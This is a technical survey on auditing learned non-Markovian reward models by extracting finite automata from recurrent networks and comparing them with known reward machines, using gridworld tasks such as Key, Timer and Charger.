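# Auditing learned history-dependent rewards by comparing extracted automata with known reward machines

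## Reward machines and what an audit compares

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment one step at a time, receives a numerical reward after each step, and learns by trial and error to increase its return, the total reward over an episode. The standard model of such a problem, the Markov decision process, lets the reward depend only on the current state of the environment, the action and the resulting state. Many tasks need a reward that also depends on earlier events, which the literature calls a non-Markovian reward. For example, an agent that has to fetch a coffee and carry it to an office should earn nothing for entering the office without the coffee, but its position on the floor plan is the same either way.

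History also gets in through the people who do the judging. Reward modelling is the practice of learning a reward function from human feedback instead of programming it, and most work on it supposes that a person scores each moment of a trajectory (the states and actions of one episode, in order) separately and then adds up the scores. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, drop that supposition. Their examples include gymnastics judges, who can score a chain of manoeuvres although the start and end of each are hard to define formally, and a traveller whose star rating for a holiday leans on its best moment and its last. They write the return of a trajectory as

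G = Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, hₜ₊₁), where hₜ₊₁ = δ(hₜ, sₜ, aₜ).

sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, and h is a hidden state that accumulates whatever the judge carries forward. Events in the environment change h, but h has no effect on the environment.

If the agent is given h along with s, the reward again depends only on the present. This leaves open what form h takes. Early and colleagues learn it with an LSTM, a recurrent network that processes a sequence step by step and carries a vector of real numbers from each step to the next. A reward machine instead represents h with a finite set of states, which a person can inspect one by one. Comparing the network with a reward machine makes sense because both represent the same memory.

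### The machine, the labels and the trace

What Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, call a simple reward machine has these parts:

- a finite set U of states, one of which, u₀, is the start state;
- a finite set of event labels;
- a transition function δᵤ, which takes the current state and the incoming label to the next state;
- a reward output δᵣ, which takes the same pair to a number.

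A reward machine can have terminal states, which end the episode. If it outputs numbers, it is a Mealy machine, which is a finite-state machine with outputs on its transitions. A more general version outputs a reward function at each state instead of a number, which helps when the reward includes a term such as a penalty for using force.

The labels come from a labeling function. A designer picks a finite set of events, such as being at the coffee machine, and the function maps each environment step (s, a, s′) to the set of events that hold there. The sequence of labels from one trajectory is its trace. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) give an example on a 12-by-9 office grid in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*. The agent starts beside the coffee machine, steps left onto it, steps back, and walks down two cells into the office. Its trace is (nothing,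 coffee, nothing, nothing, office), which omits the coordinates and the direction of each move. This omission is harmless only if the labels keep everything the reward depends on, a condition that Parac and colleagues state explicitly. They also note that a faulty event detector leads to a wrong machine, so an audit that assumes the labeling function is correct is making a large assumption.

Reward machines cannot represent every reward. Toro Icarte and colleagues give the example of a reward that depends on how many times the agent has reached a state, since a finite machine cannot count without limit. It can, however, count up to a cap. In the Charger task of Early and colleagues, each step in a charging zone adds 0.02 to the per-step reward the agent later receives at the treasure, up to a maximum of 1, and 51 states are enough to track this. Classical machines also have difficulty with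 random rewards because they output fixed numbers. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) extends the formalism to tasks in which the same trace can yield different rewards.

### The Key task

One task in Early and colleagues' set is small enough to run by hand. The agent moves around a unit square for up to 100 steps, covering about 0.1 per step with a little noise. A rectangular zone near the bottom holds a key, and another near the top holds treasure. For each step in the treasure zone, the agent receives a reward of 1 if it has already visited the key zone and 0 if it has not. The environment state contains only the agent's coordinates, so it doesn't show whether the agent has the key.

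Three labels are enough: k for a step in the key zone, t for a step in the treasure zone, and n for a step anywhere else. The true machine has two states.

| State | on n | on k | on t |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (no key) | stay, pay 0 | go to u₁, pay 0 | stay, pay 0 |
| u₁ (key) | stay, pay 0 | stay, pay 0 | stay, pay 1 |

The machine starts in u₀. On the trace n t t, it stays there and outputs rewards 0, 0, 0, for a return of 0. On the trace k n t t, the k moves the machine to u₁ and gives reward 0, the n gives 0, and each t gives 1, so the rewards are 0, 0, 1, 1 and the return is 2.

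Both traces end in t t, and the agent may stand on the same two spots in each. Any function of position alone must therefore get at least one of them wrong. Early and colleagues trained a network with no memory as a baseline, and its mean squared error on the return was 7.76, compared with 0.36 to 0.49 for their three LSTM designs. The gap is much smaller for the reward at single steps (0.011 for the baseline, 0.001 for the best LSTM), presumably because most steps give no reward whether or not the agent has the key.

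Early and colleagues update the hidden state before computing the reward. The order makes no difference in the Key task, because the key and treasure zones do not overlap, so no step can both fetch the key and collect treasure. If they did overlap, the step on which the agent first entered the shared area would earn a reward of 1 under this order and 0 under the opposite one. An auditor who wrote the reward machine with the opposite order would then wrongly report an error in the network.

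### Three objects and the comparisons between them

An audit involves a true machine M\*, a network N and an extracted machine M̂. M\* generated the training labels, and N is the recurrent reward model trained on them. An algorithm derives M̂ from N, for instance by clustering N's hidden vectors or by querying N. Comparing N with M\* tests whether training worked. Agreement between M̂ and N is called fidelity, and agreement between M̂ and M\* is called correctness.

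*On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) distinguishes two reasons for extracting machines from networks. Some researchers want to understand how a network represents a language internally, which calls for fidelity, the extracted machine's agreement with the network. Others want a good symbolic approximation of the target automaton, which calls for correctness, the machine's agreement with that target. An auditor of reward models needs to measure both, because a machine that is faithful to a badly trained network should be incorrect, and its errors reveal the network's fault.

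An audit can also compare N with M\* directly, without extracting an automaton. *Representing Formal Languages* (2019) relates recurrent networks to the smallest true automaton, for languages that need up to 14 states. Early and colleagues made a similar comparison by eye, plotting the two-dimensional hidden vectors of their best Key model. Vectors with and without the key fall into separate regions, which split further by horizontal position according to the agent's two possible starting zones. The plot is good evidence that the network tracks the key, but it is not a machine that an auditor can run a trace through.

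*Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines a machine as encoding a reward function if, for every trajectory of the environment, the machine's outputs on the label sequence equal the rewards along the trajectory. Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries*, use a stricter standard, exact equivalence over all label sequences, including any the environment cannot produce. For example, the trace k n t t is a legal input to the Key machine, but the simulator will practically never generate it because the zones lie 0.4 apart and the agent covers about 0.1 per step. Two machines that differ only on such traces pass the first test but fail the stricter one.

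Hsiung and colleagues also define a looser relation, order-respecting equivalence, which requires only that two machines rank every pair of sequences the same way. A Key machine that gave a reward of 5 per treasure step would satisfy it. This may be the fairer standard for a network that learned from rankings, since rankings alone do not determine the size of a reward.

Papers on automaton extraction use "accuracy" for two different measures. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017) reports accuracies of over 99%, measured against the networks, so the figure is fidelity. In other papers, "accuracy" means agreement with the true labels. *Towards Interpreting Recurrent Neural Networks through Probabilistic Abstraction* (2019) reports accuracy from 70% to nearly 90% and fidelity from 82% to over 95% for the same extracted models. A reader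 who mistook the fidelity range for the accuracy range would overestimate how well those models agree with the true labels.

### How the errors add up

Choose a probability distribution over trajectories, and let d(A, B) be the probability that A and B give different reward sequences on a trajectory drawn from it. Then

d(N, M\*) ≤ d(N, M̂) + d(M̂, M\*).

The inequality holds because on any trajectory where N and M\* differ, M̂ must differ from at least one of them. Every trajectory that adds to the left side therefore adds to the right side too.

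All three rates must refer to the same distribution, so a fidelity figure from one test set cannot be combined with a correctness figure from another. A network also outputs real numbers such as 0.97 rather than exactly 1. Rounding each output to the nearest legal reward before comparing solves this. Treating outputs as equal when they lie within some tolerance does not work, because 0.9 may be close enough to 1.0, and 1.0 to 1.1, while 0.9 and 1.1 are too far apart.

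The inequality is useful when both terms on the right are small. If the extracted machine disagrees with the network on 1% of trajectories and with the true machine on 2%, the network is wrong on at most 3%. When the terms are large, the bound barely limits the network's possible error. Suppose a network has learned the Key task perfectly, but a poor extraction merges its hidden vectors into a single state that gives a reward of 1 on every t. On random traces of three labels, with n, k and t equally likely, this one-state machine errs whenever a t comes before any k, which happens in 13 of the 27 possible traces. Both terms on the right are then 13/27, or about 48%, so the bound allows an error rate of up to 96%, although the network's actual error rate is zero. An auditor who looked only at the extracted machine would wrongly report that the reward model rewards treasure without the key.

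Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) report a similar case in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction*. They extracted accept-or-reject automata from several kinds of recurrent network trained on the Tomita grammars, seven simple rules that sort strings of 0s and 1s into accepted and rejected. They flipped the labels of four training strings to make the test less trivial. On the seventh grammar, one architecture, the MI-RNN, classified about 99% of strings correctly, but the automaton extracted from it agreed with it on only 40%. If both figures come from the same test strings, the inequality (with its roles exchanged) puts the automaton's own accuracy within about a percentage point of 40%, so nearly all the disagreement came from the automaton's errors.

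Wang and colleagues attribute the result to the architecture's sensitivity to label noise. But the extraction sorted the hidden vectors into 20 clusters, and when they varied that number from 6 to 30 in a follow-up, fidelity rose with it. This suggests that the extraction was at least as likely a cause. The exact figure comes from a single trial, so it deserves little weight.

A larger experiment in the same paper supports the point. Wang and colleagues extracted automata 130 times per grammar from second-order networks (in which the input and hidden state multiply each other) with 100% test accuracy. Between 50% and 100% of the extracted automata were correct, depending on the grammar, with an average of 75%. Since the networks made no test errors, the extraction caused every failure. Some failures were inevitable because some trials used only three clusters, too few for any automaton that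 needs more than three states.

Extraction can also make a network look more correct than it is, which is probably the worse error for an auditor. The procedure Wang and colleagues describe keeps only the more frequent transitions between clusters. A Key network might, for example, wrongly reward reaching the treasure without the key after the agent has lingered in one particular corner, which rarely happens in the data. Dropping rare transitions could delete this flaw and leave exactly the two-state machine in the table above. Correctness would then be perfect, and the flaw would appear only as a slight shortfall in fidelity. When M̂ equals M\*, that shortfall is the network's error rate, so dismissing it as noise is a mistake.

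High agreement does not guarantee that the extracted machine is correct. In *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (2022), the automata extracted for the seventh Tomita grammar reached nearly 100% accuracy on every run, but only three in five runs recovered the correct automaton.

### Why the benchmarks come with known machines

An auditor can calculate correctness, or the network's own error, only where M\* has been written down. This is why so much of the work uses two gridworlds with tasks that researchers have written as reward machines. OfficeWorld has four standard tasks, including delivering coffee without stepping on the decorations and patrolling four locations in turn. CraftWorld, a simplified two-dimensional Minecraft, has ten, from making a plank (get wood, use the toolshed) to getting a gem, which takes five events.

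Hsiung and colleagues show how much can be measured when the true reward machine is known. Their algorithm learns reward machines by asking a teacher which of two label sequences is better and whether its current guess is right. A teacher with access to the true machine can answer the second question exactly, using a standard algorithm for comparing automata, or approximately, by testing random sequences. They ran the approximate version 100 times on each of the 14 tasks and counted how often the learned machine classified every test sequence correctly. They take this as a sign that the machine is identical to the true one except for the names of its states. They also trained agents on the learned and true machines and compared the returns. As the number of test sequences per question grew, the share of correct machines went to 1 and the loss in return went to 0. The experiments don't involve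 a network, so the result concerns only correctness, but the same measurements apply to a machine extracted from a network.

The known reward machine in an audit should be the one that produced the labels. The CraftWorld tasks began as fixed sequences of subgoals. Toro Icarte and colleagues removed the unnecessary orderings when they turned the tasks into reward machines, so an agent making a bridge can collect the iron and the wood in either order. If a network were trained on the strict version and audited against the relaxed one, the required order of iron and wood would look like the network's error, even though it came from the labels.

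This setup is less realistic. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, learn both the machine and its labeling function without seeing any rewards or labels, which is a much harder problem, but they also demonstrate the method on grid worlds. Early and colleagues used synthetic labels because experiments with people are costly. They acknowledge that people differ from this synthetic source because they find it easier to rank two trajectories than to give one a number, can label only a small part of the data, and are sometimes unsure.

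## Getting a comparable machine out of a recurrent reward model

The networks that Early and colleagues built are the natural candidates for an audit, because the rewards they learn have known machines behind them. Early and colleagues train them by multiple instance learning, a form of supervised learning in which each training label belongs to a group of items, called a bag, and the single items have no labels. Here the bag is a trajectory, the items are its state-action pairs and the label is the return. Training minimizes the squared error

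Σᵢ ( G(ξᵢ) − Σₜ R′(sᵢₜ, aᵢₜ, h′ᵢ,ₜ₊₁) )²,

where ξᵢ is the i-th trajectory and the primes mark learned quantities. The reward of a single step never enters the training data.

This matters for the comparison because different reward sequences can have the same total. Suppose a network outputs every treasure reward in the Key task one step late. On the trace k n t t n, the true rewards are 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 and the late ones are 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, so both returns are 2. The returns differ only if the trajectory ends in the treasure zone, because the late network never outputs the last reward. A step-by-step comparison would count this network as wrong on nearly every successful trajectory, while a comparison of returns would show an error of at most 1. The auditor should decide which comparison to make before extracting a machine.

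### The architectures and the machines they resemble

All of Early and colleagues' networks begin with a feature extractor, which turns each input into a vector, and end with a head network, which produces the prediction. The LSTM designs put an LSTM between the two. The Embedding Space LSTM, an existing design, passes only the final hidden state to the head, which predicts the return directly. The difference between the predicted returns at successive steps then gives the reward. The Instance Space LSTM passes every hidden state to the head, which outputs a reward for that step, and the network adds up the rewards.

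In the plain Instance Space LSTM, the hidden state has to contain everything that determines the reward, including the agent's current position. Early and colleagues therefore built a variant with a skip connection that joins the current feature vector to the hidden state and passes both to the head. The hidden state can then, in principle, hold only information about earlier steps.

The two designs correspond to different kinds of machine. With the skip connection, the reward depends on the memory and the current input, as in a Mealy machine. Without it, the reward depends on the hidden state alone, as in a Moore machine, whose outputs belong to its states. The Key task needs two states as a Mealy machine but three as a Moore machine:

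| State | Reward on arrival | on n | on k | on t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No key | 0 | No key | Key, outside treasure | No key |
| Key, outside treasure | 0 | Key, outside treasure | Key, outside treasure | Key, in treasure |
| Key, in treasure | 1 | Key, outside treasure | Key, outside treasure | Key, in treasure |

An auditor who extracted this machine from a perfect network and compared its state count with that of the two-state reward machine would report an extra state. Converting both machines to the same format and minimizing them removes the difference.

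### What the hidden-state plots leave out

Early and colleagues limited the hidden state to two numbers because they knew in advance that two were enough for all their tasks, and because they could then plot it directly. The Moving task uses both numbers because its treasure zone slides left and right, so the network has to track the zone's position and direction.

In the plots, the skip-connection model separates the true states most clearly. In the Timer task, where the treasure gives a reward of −1 per step up to step 50 and +1 afterwards, the hidden vectors lie along a curve ordered by time and are sparser around step 50. Early and colleagues also tracked the hidden state along hand-written probe trajectories. They did not group the vectors into states or tabulate the transitions between groups, so they did not extract a machine.

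The plots also omit part of the memory. An LSTM carries two vectors of the same size from step to step, the hidden state and the cell state, so two trajectories can reach the same point in the plot and still receive different rewards later. Anyone clustering these vectors should join them first, as *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth* (Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues, 2023) does for its LSTMs. For Early and colleagues' networks, the joined vector has four numbers per step.

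### Choosing the labels

These networks take raw positions as input, while a reward machine takes event labels. The safest way to connect them is to run real trajectories through the network and label each step afterwards. Alternatively, the auditor can choose one position to represent each label, then feed in any trace. But the agent moves too slowly to produce some traces, such as k t, and the auditor might learn very little about the rewards an agent would receive from the network's response to them.

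Labels can be too coarse to capture the information the network uses. If a network gave a reward of 0.8 in the left half of the treasure zone and 1.2 in the right half, two trajectories with the same trace could earn different rewards, and no deterministic machine over n, k and t could match both. One can check for this by collecting many trajectories that share a trace and measuring the variation in the network's rewards among them, which no choice of clusters will remove.

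Labels can also contain too much information. In the Moving task, the label "inside the treasure zone" already depends on the zone's current position, so a one-state machine gives every reward correctly and the audit no longer tests the network's memory. If the labels instead mark fixed regions of the square, the machine has to track the zone through a cycle of about 80 steps.

Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025), in *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, extract automata whose inputs can come from very large or infinite sets, such as vectors of real numbers. An auditor could therefore postpone choosing labels, but would still have to translate the extracted automaton into the true machine's labels before comparing the two.

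### Grouping hidden vectors into states

The simplest rule is to treat every distinct hidden vector as a state. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) uses this method, which is exact because two input sequences that lead to the same vector will still share a vector after any identical further input. Position noise makes exact matches unlikely in the Key task, so the auditor has to treat nearby vectors as the same state.

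One way to extract an automaton is to divide each coordinate of the network's hidden state into equal intervals. Ten intervals on each of four coordinates give 10,000 cells, which is manageable, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, tried just two intervals per coordinate on networks with at least 50 coordinates. After 1,000 seconds they had no complete automaton, and the partial ones often had more than 60,000 states.

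Clustering scales better. The usual choice is k-means, which divides the vectors into a preset number of groups around their averages. Muškardin and colleagues tested it and several alternatives on 1,350 networks trained on 59 regular languages, whose true automata had up to 12 states. They scored each cluster c by its ambiguity,

amb(c) = − Σ_q p(q|c) log p(q|c),

where p(q|c) is the share of the cluster's vectors that belong to true state q, and the base of the logarithm is the number of true states. A score of 0 means that the cluster contains vectors from only one true state, and 1 means an even mixture of all of them.

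With eight clusters per true state, k-means reached zero ambiguity in 58% of the networks. Ambiguity averaged 0.018 but reached 0.67 in the worst case. A supervised classifier with access to the true states separated the vectors perfectly in 91% of the networks, so the vectors often contained the right distinctions where k-means missed them. Mean shift scored better still at its finest settings, but it sometimes produced about 1,500 clusters from 2,500 vectors, and clusters that small are almost certain to be pure.

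Using eight clusters per true state also requires knowing the true machine. Even when M\* is available, using it to tune the extraction is risky, because an auditor who tries many cluster counts and keeps the machine closest to M\* will tend to find good agreement whatever the network has learned. Choosing the count by the extracted machine's fidelity to the network avoids this problem.

### Filling in transitions and resolving conflicts

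Once the groups are fixed, the auditor runs trajectories through the network and counts how often each label leads from one group to another. If a group contains vectors from two true states, the same label may lead from it to different groups. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) point out in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* that this makes a deterministic network look random. They keep only the most frequent transition for each group and label, then minimize the automaton. On most of the Tomita grammars, their automata were inaccurate and varied widely when they used fewer than eight groups. Extra groups did less harm because they tended to collect outliers that minimization later removed.

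The most frequent transition depends on which trajectories the auditor samples. For the Key task, Early and colleagues generated 5,000 trajectories from random actions and kept them in fixed proportions: half reached the treasure with the key, a quarter found the key but no treasure, and a quarter never found the key. If a clustering put all the hidden vectors from this data into one group, most treasure steps in the group would have a reward of 1, so a majority rule would produce the one-state machine that rewards treasure even without the key. If most treasure visits in the sample were made without the key, the same clustering would produce a machine that never gives a reward.

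Weiss and colleagues resolve such conflicts by querying the network. Suppose one group contains the hidden vectors reached by n and by k. The continuation t should separate them, so the auditor runs n t and k t through the network. If the final rewards are 0 and 1, the group has to be split, however rare either trace is in the data.

### Querying the network as a black box

Weiss and colleagues base the whole extraction on this kind of question, using L\*, an algorithm for learning automata from a teacher. L\* keeps a table with a row for each starting trace and a column for each continuation. Starting traces that give the same results on every continuation so far share a state. In the Key task, the rows for the empty trace and k differ as soon as t becomes a column, because t earns a reward of 0 after the empty trace and 1 after k, and this difference already gives the two states of the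 true machine.

When the table is complete, L\* proposes an automaton, which must be checked against the teacher. This check can't be done exactly when the teacher is a network. Weiss and colleagues therefore build a second, rougher automaton from regions of the network's hidden space, starting with a single region, and look for strings on which the two automata disagree. They run the network on each such string to see which automaton is wrong. If it is the proposed one, they give L\* the string as a counterexample, and if it is the rougher one, they split a region. Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud follow the same general plan but divide the hidden space with hyperplanes.

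An advantage of this approach is that concrete inputs to the network justify every state in the final automaton. In 36 of 54 experiments on random languages, the procedure returned exactly the automaton that had generated the training data. But it can stop too early. In one LSTM experiment, it accepted a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly.

Other versions search for counterexamples by testing, without analysing the hidden space. Muškardin, Aichernig and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks*, use the current model to guide the tests. The amount of testing affects the size of the machine. Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig (2023), in *Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers*, describe their winning entry in an extraction competition. For one network, they extracted an 8-state automaton with 100%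 accuracy, but a stronger test led to one with 10 states. For another, an 18-state automaton had an error rate of 0.0002% on unseen validation data, but stronger tests produced many counterexamples and the automaton grew substantially. They suspect that this network had learned a regular language imperfectly. If so, the small automaton may be close to the true one, and many of the additional states describe the network's mistakes.

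This is useful in an audit, but it can make the result unreadable. Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM to recognize simple email addresses, and it reached 100% accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Their method soon found counterexamples such as "25.net", which the network wrongly accepted, but then ran out of time with a 134-state automaton that was hardly better than chance on the training set. Extraction with k-means returned an automaton that rejected every string, so the counterexamples were more informative than either automaton.

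### Rounding the rewards

Weiss and colleagues' networks output only yes or no. With a reward model's unrounded outputs, a difference between 0.97 and 0.98 would be enough for L\* to create a new state. In their competition entry, Muškardin and colleagues sort the outputs observed on a validation set, divide them into intervals containing equal numbers of outputs, and average each interval. They then round each new output to the nearest average. For the ten networks in this part of the competition, they used between 10 and 200 intervals and obtained machines with 55 to 1,412 states. More intervals make the machine more accurate but slower to learn.

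Cutting the list into equal parts works poorly for rewards, because most steps in tasks like Key give zero reward. Suppose 90% of the outputs lie near 0 and 10% near 1, and the auditor uses three intervals. The lower two contain only noise around 0, which can create spurious states. The top one mixes all the 1s with more than twice as many 0s, so its average is about 0.3. The extracted machine would therefore assign 0.3 to a treasure step whose true reward is 1. Rounding to the true machine's legal rewards avoids this.

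That kind of rounding has limits too. In the Timer task, Early and colleagues' model takes two steps to switch from negative to positive reward instead of one. If the reward in between is close to 0, it rounds to 0, a valid reward in that task because the agent earns 0 outside the treasure zone. The extracted machine then needs an extra state to represent an error that lasts one step.

In the Charger task, rewards for neighboring charge levels differ by 0.02, so an error of just over 0.01 can move a reward to the wrong level. Rounding to the nearest 0.1 is more forgiving, but it only shrinks the minimal machine from 51 states to 49, because only the states with 48, 49 and 50 units of charge become equivalent. For example, agents with 10 and 11 units earn the same rounded reward if they go straight to the treasure. If both first charge for another 37 steps, they reach 47 and 48 units, and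 their rewards round to 0.9 and 1.0. An extraction that tests only short continuations would merge many more states and make the network's memory look coarser than it is.

### Traces the network never saw in training

A machine gives a reward for every trace, including traces the network wasn't trained on. Early and colleagues show how this can matter with a probe in which the agent enters the treasure zone without the key and stays there until the episode ends. The hidden state of their best Key model gradually drifts into the region that normally means the agent has the key. They suspect that the training data caused this, since their selection favored treasure visits with the key and probably left very few long visits without it.

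The extraction method largely determines whether this flaw appears in the machine. Clustering would probably drop it along with other rare transitions, while L\* would include it if some query contained enough treasure steps in a row. If the network first gave a reward on the twentieth consecutive step, for example, an exact machine would need at least 20 states instead of two, because it would have to count the steps. An auditor who saw only the state count might blame the extraction for a fault in the reward model.

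The length of the training sequences has a similar effect. Wang and colleagues trained their networks only on strings of at least three symbols, and the extracted automata reproduced that limit. They had 6 states instead of the correct 5 for the third Tomita grammar, 5 instead of 4 for the fourth, and 7 instead of 5 for the seventh. Early and colleagues' navigation episodes always last 100 steps, so longer traces test the network on sequences that occur in neither its training nor the agent's task. The auditor should set a maximum trace length and use it both to extract the machine and to compare it.

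### Evidence for the whole audit

A limited literature search found no study that trains a recurrent reward model, extracts a machine from it and compares that machine with the true one, though such a study may exist. The newest papers it found address related problems. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) is about state abstractions in transformers, and *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) is about machines that turn one sequence into another.

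In the closest work on reward machines themselves, Shehab and colleagues infer the machine from an agent's states and policy. They also describe an active version that requests extensions of particular trajectories when the existing data are not enough. Their method involves no reward network, so it cannot show whether one has learned the wrong reward. Muškardin and colleagues use a more similar method, extracting automata from networks. When their clusters were unambiguous, these automata could be minimized to match the true ones. Some of their networks had several possible outputs, like a reward model with a few legal rewards. But their networks took discrete symbols as input and were trained on a correct label for each sequence, which is much more direct information than the sum of 100 unseen rewards.

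Early and colleagues released their code and trained models, so the Key task would be a practical place to try the full procedure. They trained each design ten times, so an auditor could also measure how much the extracted machine varies between networks that learned the same task.

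## Scoring structure: state counts, isomorphism and partial matches

Two machines can give the same rewards on every trace and still have different diagrams, as the two-state and three-state versions of the Key machine do. Any structural score comparing an extracted machine with the true one should therefore start by minimizing both.

### Minimization

Two states are equivalent if they give the same rewards on every future trace. No algorithm can try every future trace, because there are infinitely many. Minimization instead starts with large groups of states and splits them:

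1. Delete every state that no trace reaches from the start state.
2. Put two states in the same group if they give the same reward on each single label.
3. If some label takes two states of one group to different groups, split that group accordingly.
4. Repeat step 3 until no group splits, then turn each group into one state.

Comparing the three-state Moore machine for the Key task with a reward machine requires first moving each state's reward onto the transitions that enter it. The states are A (no key), B (key, outside the treasure) and C (key, in the treasure). On the labels n, k and t, A gives rewards 0, 0, 0, while B and C both give 0, 0, 1. The first groups are therefore {A} and {B, C}. Every label takes both B and C to a state in {B, C}, so no group splits and the minimal machine has two states.

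Each pass through step 3 extends the futures being compared by one label, and the process stops at the first pass that splits nothing. Futures of at most n − 1 labels are therefore enough to separate all the states of a minimal machine with n states (n ≥ 2).

### When isomorphism means something

Each state in a minimal machine represents all the traces that lead to the same future rewards. These sets of traces depend only on the rewards, so two minimal machines with the same behavior are isomorphic, meaning they can differ only in the names of their states.

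Isomorphic machines always give the same rewards, but unminimized machines can give the same rewards without being isomorphic, as the two-state and three-state Key machines do. A failed isomorphism test on unminimized machines therefore doesn't show whether the extracted machine is correct.

The isomorphism test is quick because a deterministic machine leaves no choice about the renaming. The auditor pairs the two start states, then pairs the states that each label leads to, and continues until every state has a partner or a conflict appears. Renaming is a bigger problem for programs that search for machines. A machine with 51 states has 50!, or about 3 × 10⁶⁴, equivalent versions that differ only in the names of the non-start states. In *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning*, Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues (2021) add constraints that discard many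 of these duplicates, which speeds up their search for the smallest automaton.

### The Hopcroft-Karp check

An auditor can also test whether two machines are equivalent without minimizing them. John Hopcroft and Richard Karp described the method in 1971, and Hsiung and colleagues use a variant of it when their teacher has access to the true machine. It assumes that the two start states are equivalent and works out what follows:

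1. Join the two start states into one group and put the pair on a list.
2. Take a pair off the list and compare the two rewards on each label. If any differ, the machines are not equivalent.
3. For each label, find the two states it leads to. If they are in different groups, join the groups and add the new pair to the list.
4. Go back to step 2 until the list is empty. If no rewards have differed by then, the machines are equivalent.

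The table shows the check on the true Key machine, with states u₀ and u₁, and the machine with states A, B and C.

| Pair | on n | on k | on t |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ and A | both give 0, no new pair | both give 0, join u₁ and B | both give 0, no new pair |
| u₁ and B | both give 0, no new pair | both give 0, no new pair | both give 1, join u₁ and C |
| u₁ and C | both give 0, no new pair | both give 0, no new pair | both give 1, no new pair |

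The list is now empty, so the machines are equivalent. The final groups are {u₀, A} and {u₁, B, C}, so B and C are duplicates. Each join reduces the number of groups by one, so two machines with 51 states each need at most 101 joins.

Now suppose the extracted machine uses up the key. Its states v₀ and v₁ behave like u₀ and u₁, except that a treasure step from v₁ gives a reward of 1 and then returns to v₀. The check pairs u₀ with v₀ and, after k, u₁ with v₁. On t both machines give 1, but the true machine stays in u₁ while the extracted one moves to v₀, so the check has to compare u₁ with v₀. On a second t, u₁ gives 1 and v₀ gives 0. The labels so far form a distinguishing trace, k t t, which shows the auditor exactly where the machines' rewards first differ. The agent can't get from the key to the treasure in one step, but the same error appears if some n steps come between k and t.

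### The true counts for the navigation tasks

The number of states is the simplest structural score. Early and colleagues give the exact update rule for the hidden state in each task, so one can derive the true counts by working out which hidden states lead to different future rewards.

In the Key task, the hidden state is 0 or 1, and a single treasure step separates the two values. This gives 2 states.

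In the Timer task, the hidden state is the number of steps so far, which goes up by one before the machine computes the reward. The reward in the treasure zone is −1 while the count is at most 50 and +1 afterwards. The machine needs 51 states, one for each count from 0 to 49 and one for all counts of 50 or more, since every later treasure step gives +1. Some of these states are very hard to separate. For example, the states for 0 and 1 completed steps give the same rewards on every future trace of fewer than 50 labels, and their rewards differ only if the agent is in the treasure zone on the 50th step of the trace.

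The 51 charge levels of the Charger task each give a different reward in the treasure zone, so one t separates them all and the task needs all 51 states. (This assumes exact arithmetic. If a computer's rounding left the charge just below 1 after 50 steps, a further charging step would create a 52nd level.)

In the Moving task, the hidden state contains the position and velocity of the treasure zone's left edge. The edge starts at 0.4 and moves left by 0.02 per step, so it takes 20 steps to reach 0, where it turns around. It takes another 40 steps to reach 0.8 and 20 more to return to 0.4, again moving left. No two of the cycle's 80 steps have the same position and direction. Two states whose next edge positions differ give different rewards somewhere along the treasure's row. If only the direction differs, the rewards differ one step later. The task therefore needs 80 states, provided the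 labels divide the row into strips 0.02 wide. Wider strips would sometimes contain the edge of the zone, and the label would then not determine the reward.

| Task | Labels | States as a reward machine | States as a Moore machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key | key zone, treasure zone, elsewhere | 2 | 3 |
| Timer | treasure zone, elsewhere | 51 | 102 |
| Charger | charging zone, treasure zone, elsewhere | 51 | 101 |
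| Moving | strips 0.02 wide along the treasure's row, elsewhere | 80 | 160 |

The Moore counts are higher because a Moore machine needs a separate copy of a state for each reward the agent can receive on entering it.

### What a state count misses

Timer and Charger both have 51 states, but one machine counts time and the other counts visits to a zone. Early and colleagues' Lunar Lander task also has 51 states. The lander has to spend 50 steps on the landing pad before the reward switches to taking off and hovering, so the machine counts steps on the pad from 0 to 50. Its outputs are reward functions because part of the reward depends on position and speed. Extraction from a network trained on any of these tasks could produce a 51-state machine that is completely wrong. The Key machine that uses up the key also has the right number of states.

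A wrong count is just as hard to interpret. A third state in a minimized Key machine might record that the agent has spent one step in the treasure without the key, after which further treasure steps start to earn a reward. That would be a much more serious flaw than a third state caused by rounding an output badly on a single step, which is also possible. The size of the discrepancy doesn't help either. A Timer machine that is one state short, with 50 states, could switch to +1 one step early, which changes the reward on at most one step per episode, but a Key machine that is one state short can't represent the task at all.

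Sometimes the state count mainly reflects how the auditor extracted the automaton. If an extraction compares the Timer network's states on futures of at most 20 labels, it will find only 21 different states, however good the network is. The data can also limit the count. The method of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues guarantees the fewest states, but it learns a new automaton only when the agent meets a trace that the current one gets wrong. A learner like this would fit the first 50 steps of every Timer episode with a single state.

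The true machine's state count can also depend on conventions. Published reward machines often have terminal states with no outgoing transitions. Before learning them, Hsiung and colleagues add a halting state that every terminal state leads to, then remove it afterwards. In one of their examples, the count is three with this state and two without it. They also keep terminal states separate to match the original implementations, although minimization would merge any that have no future rewards.

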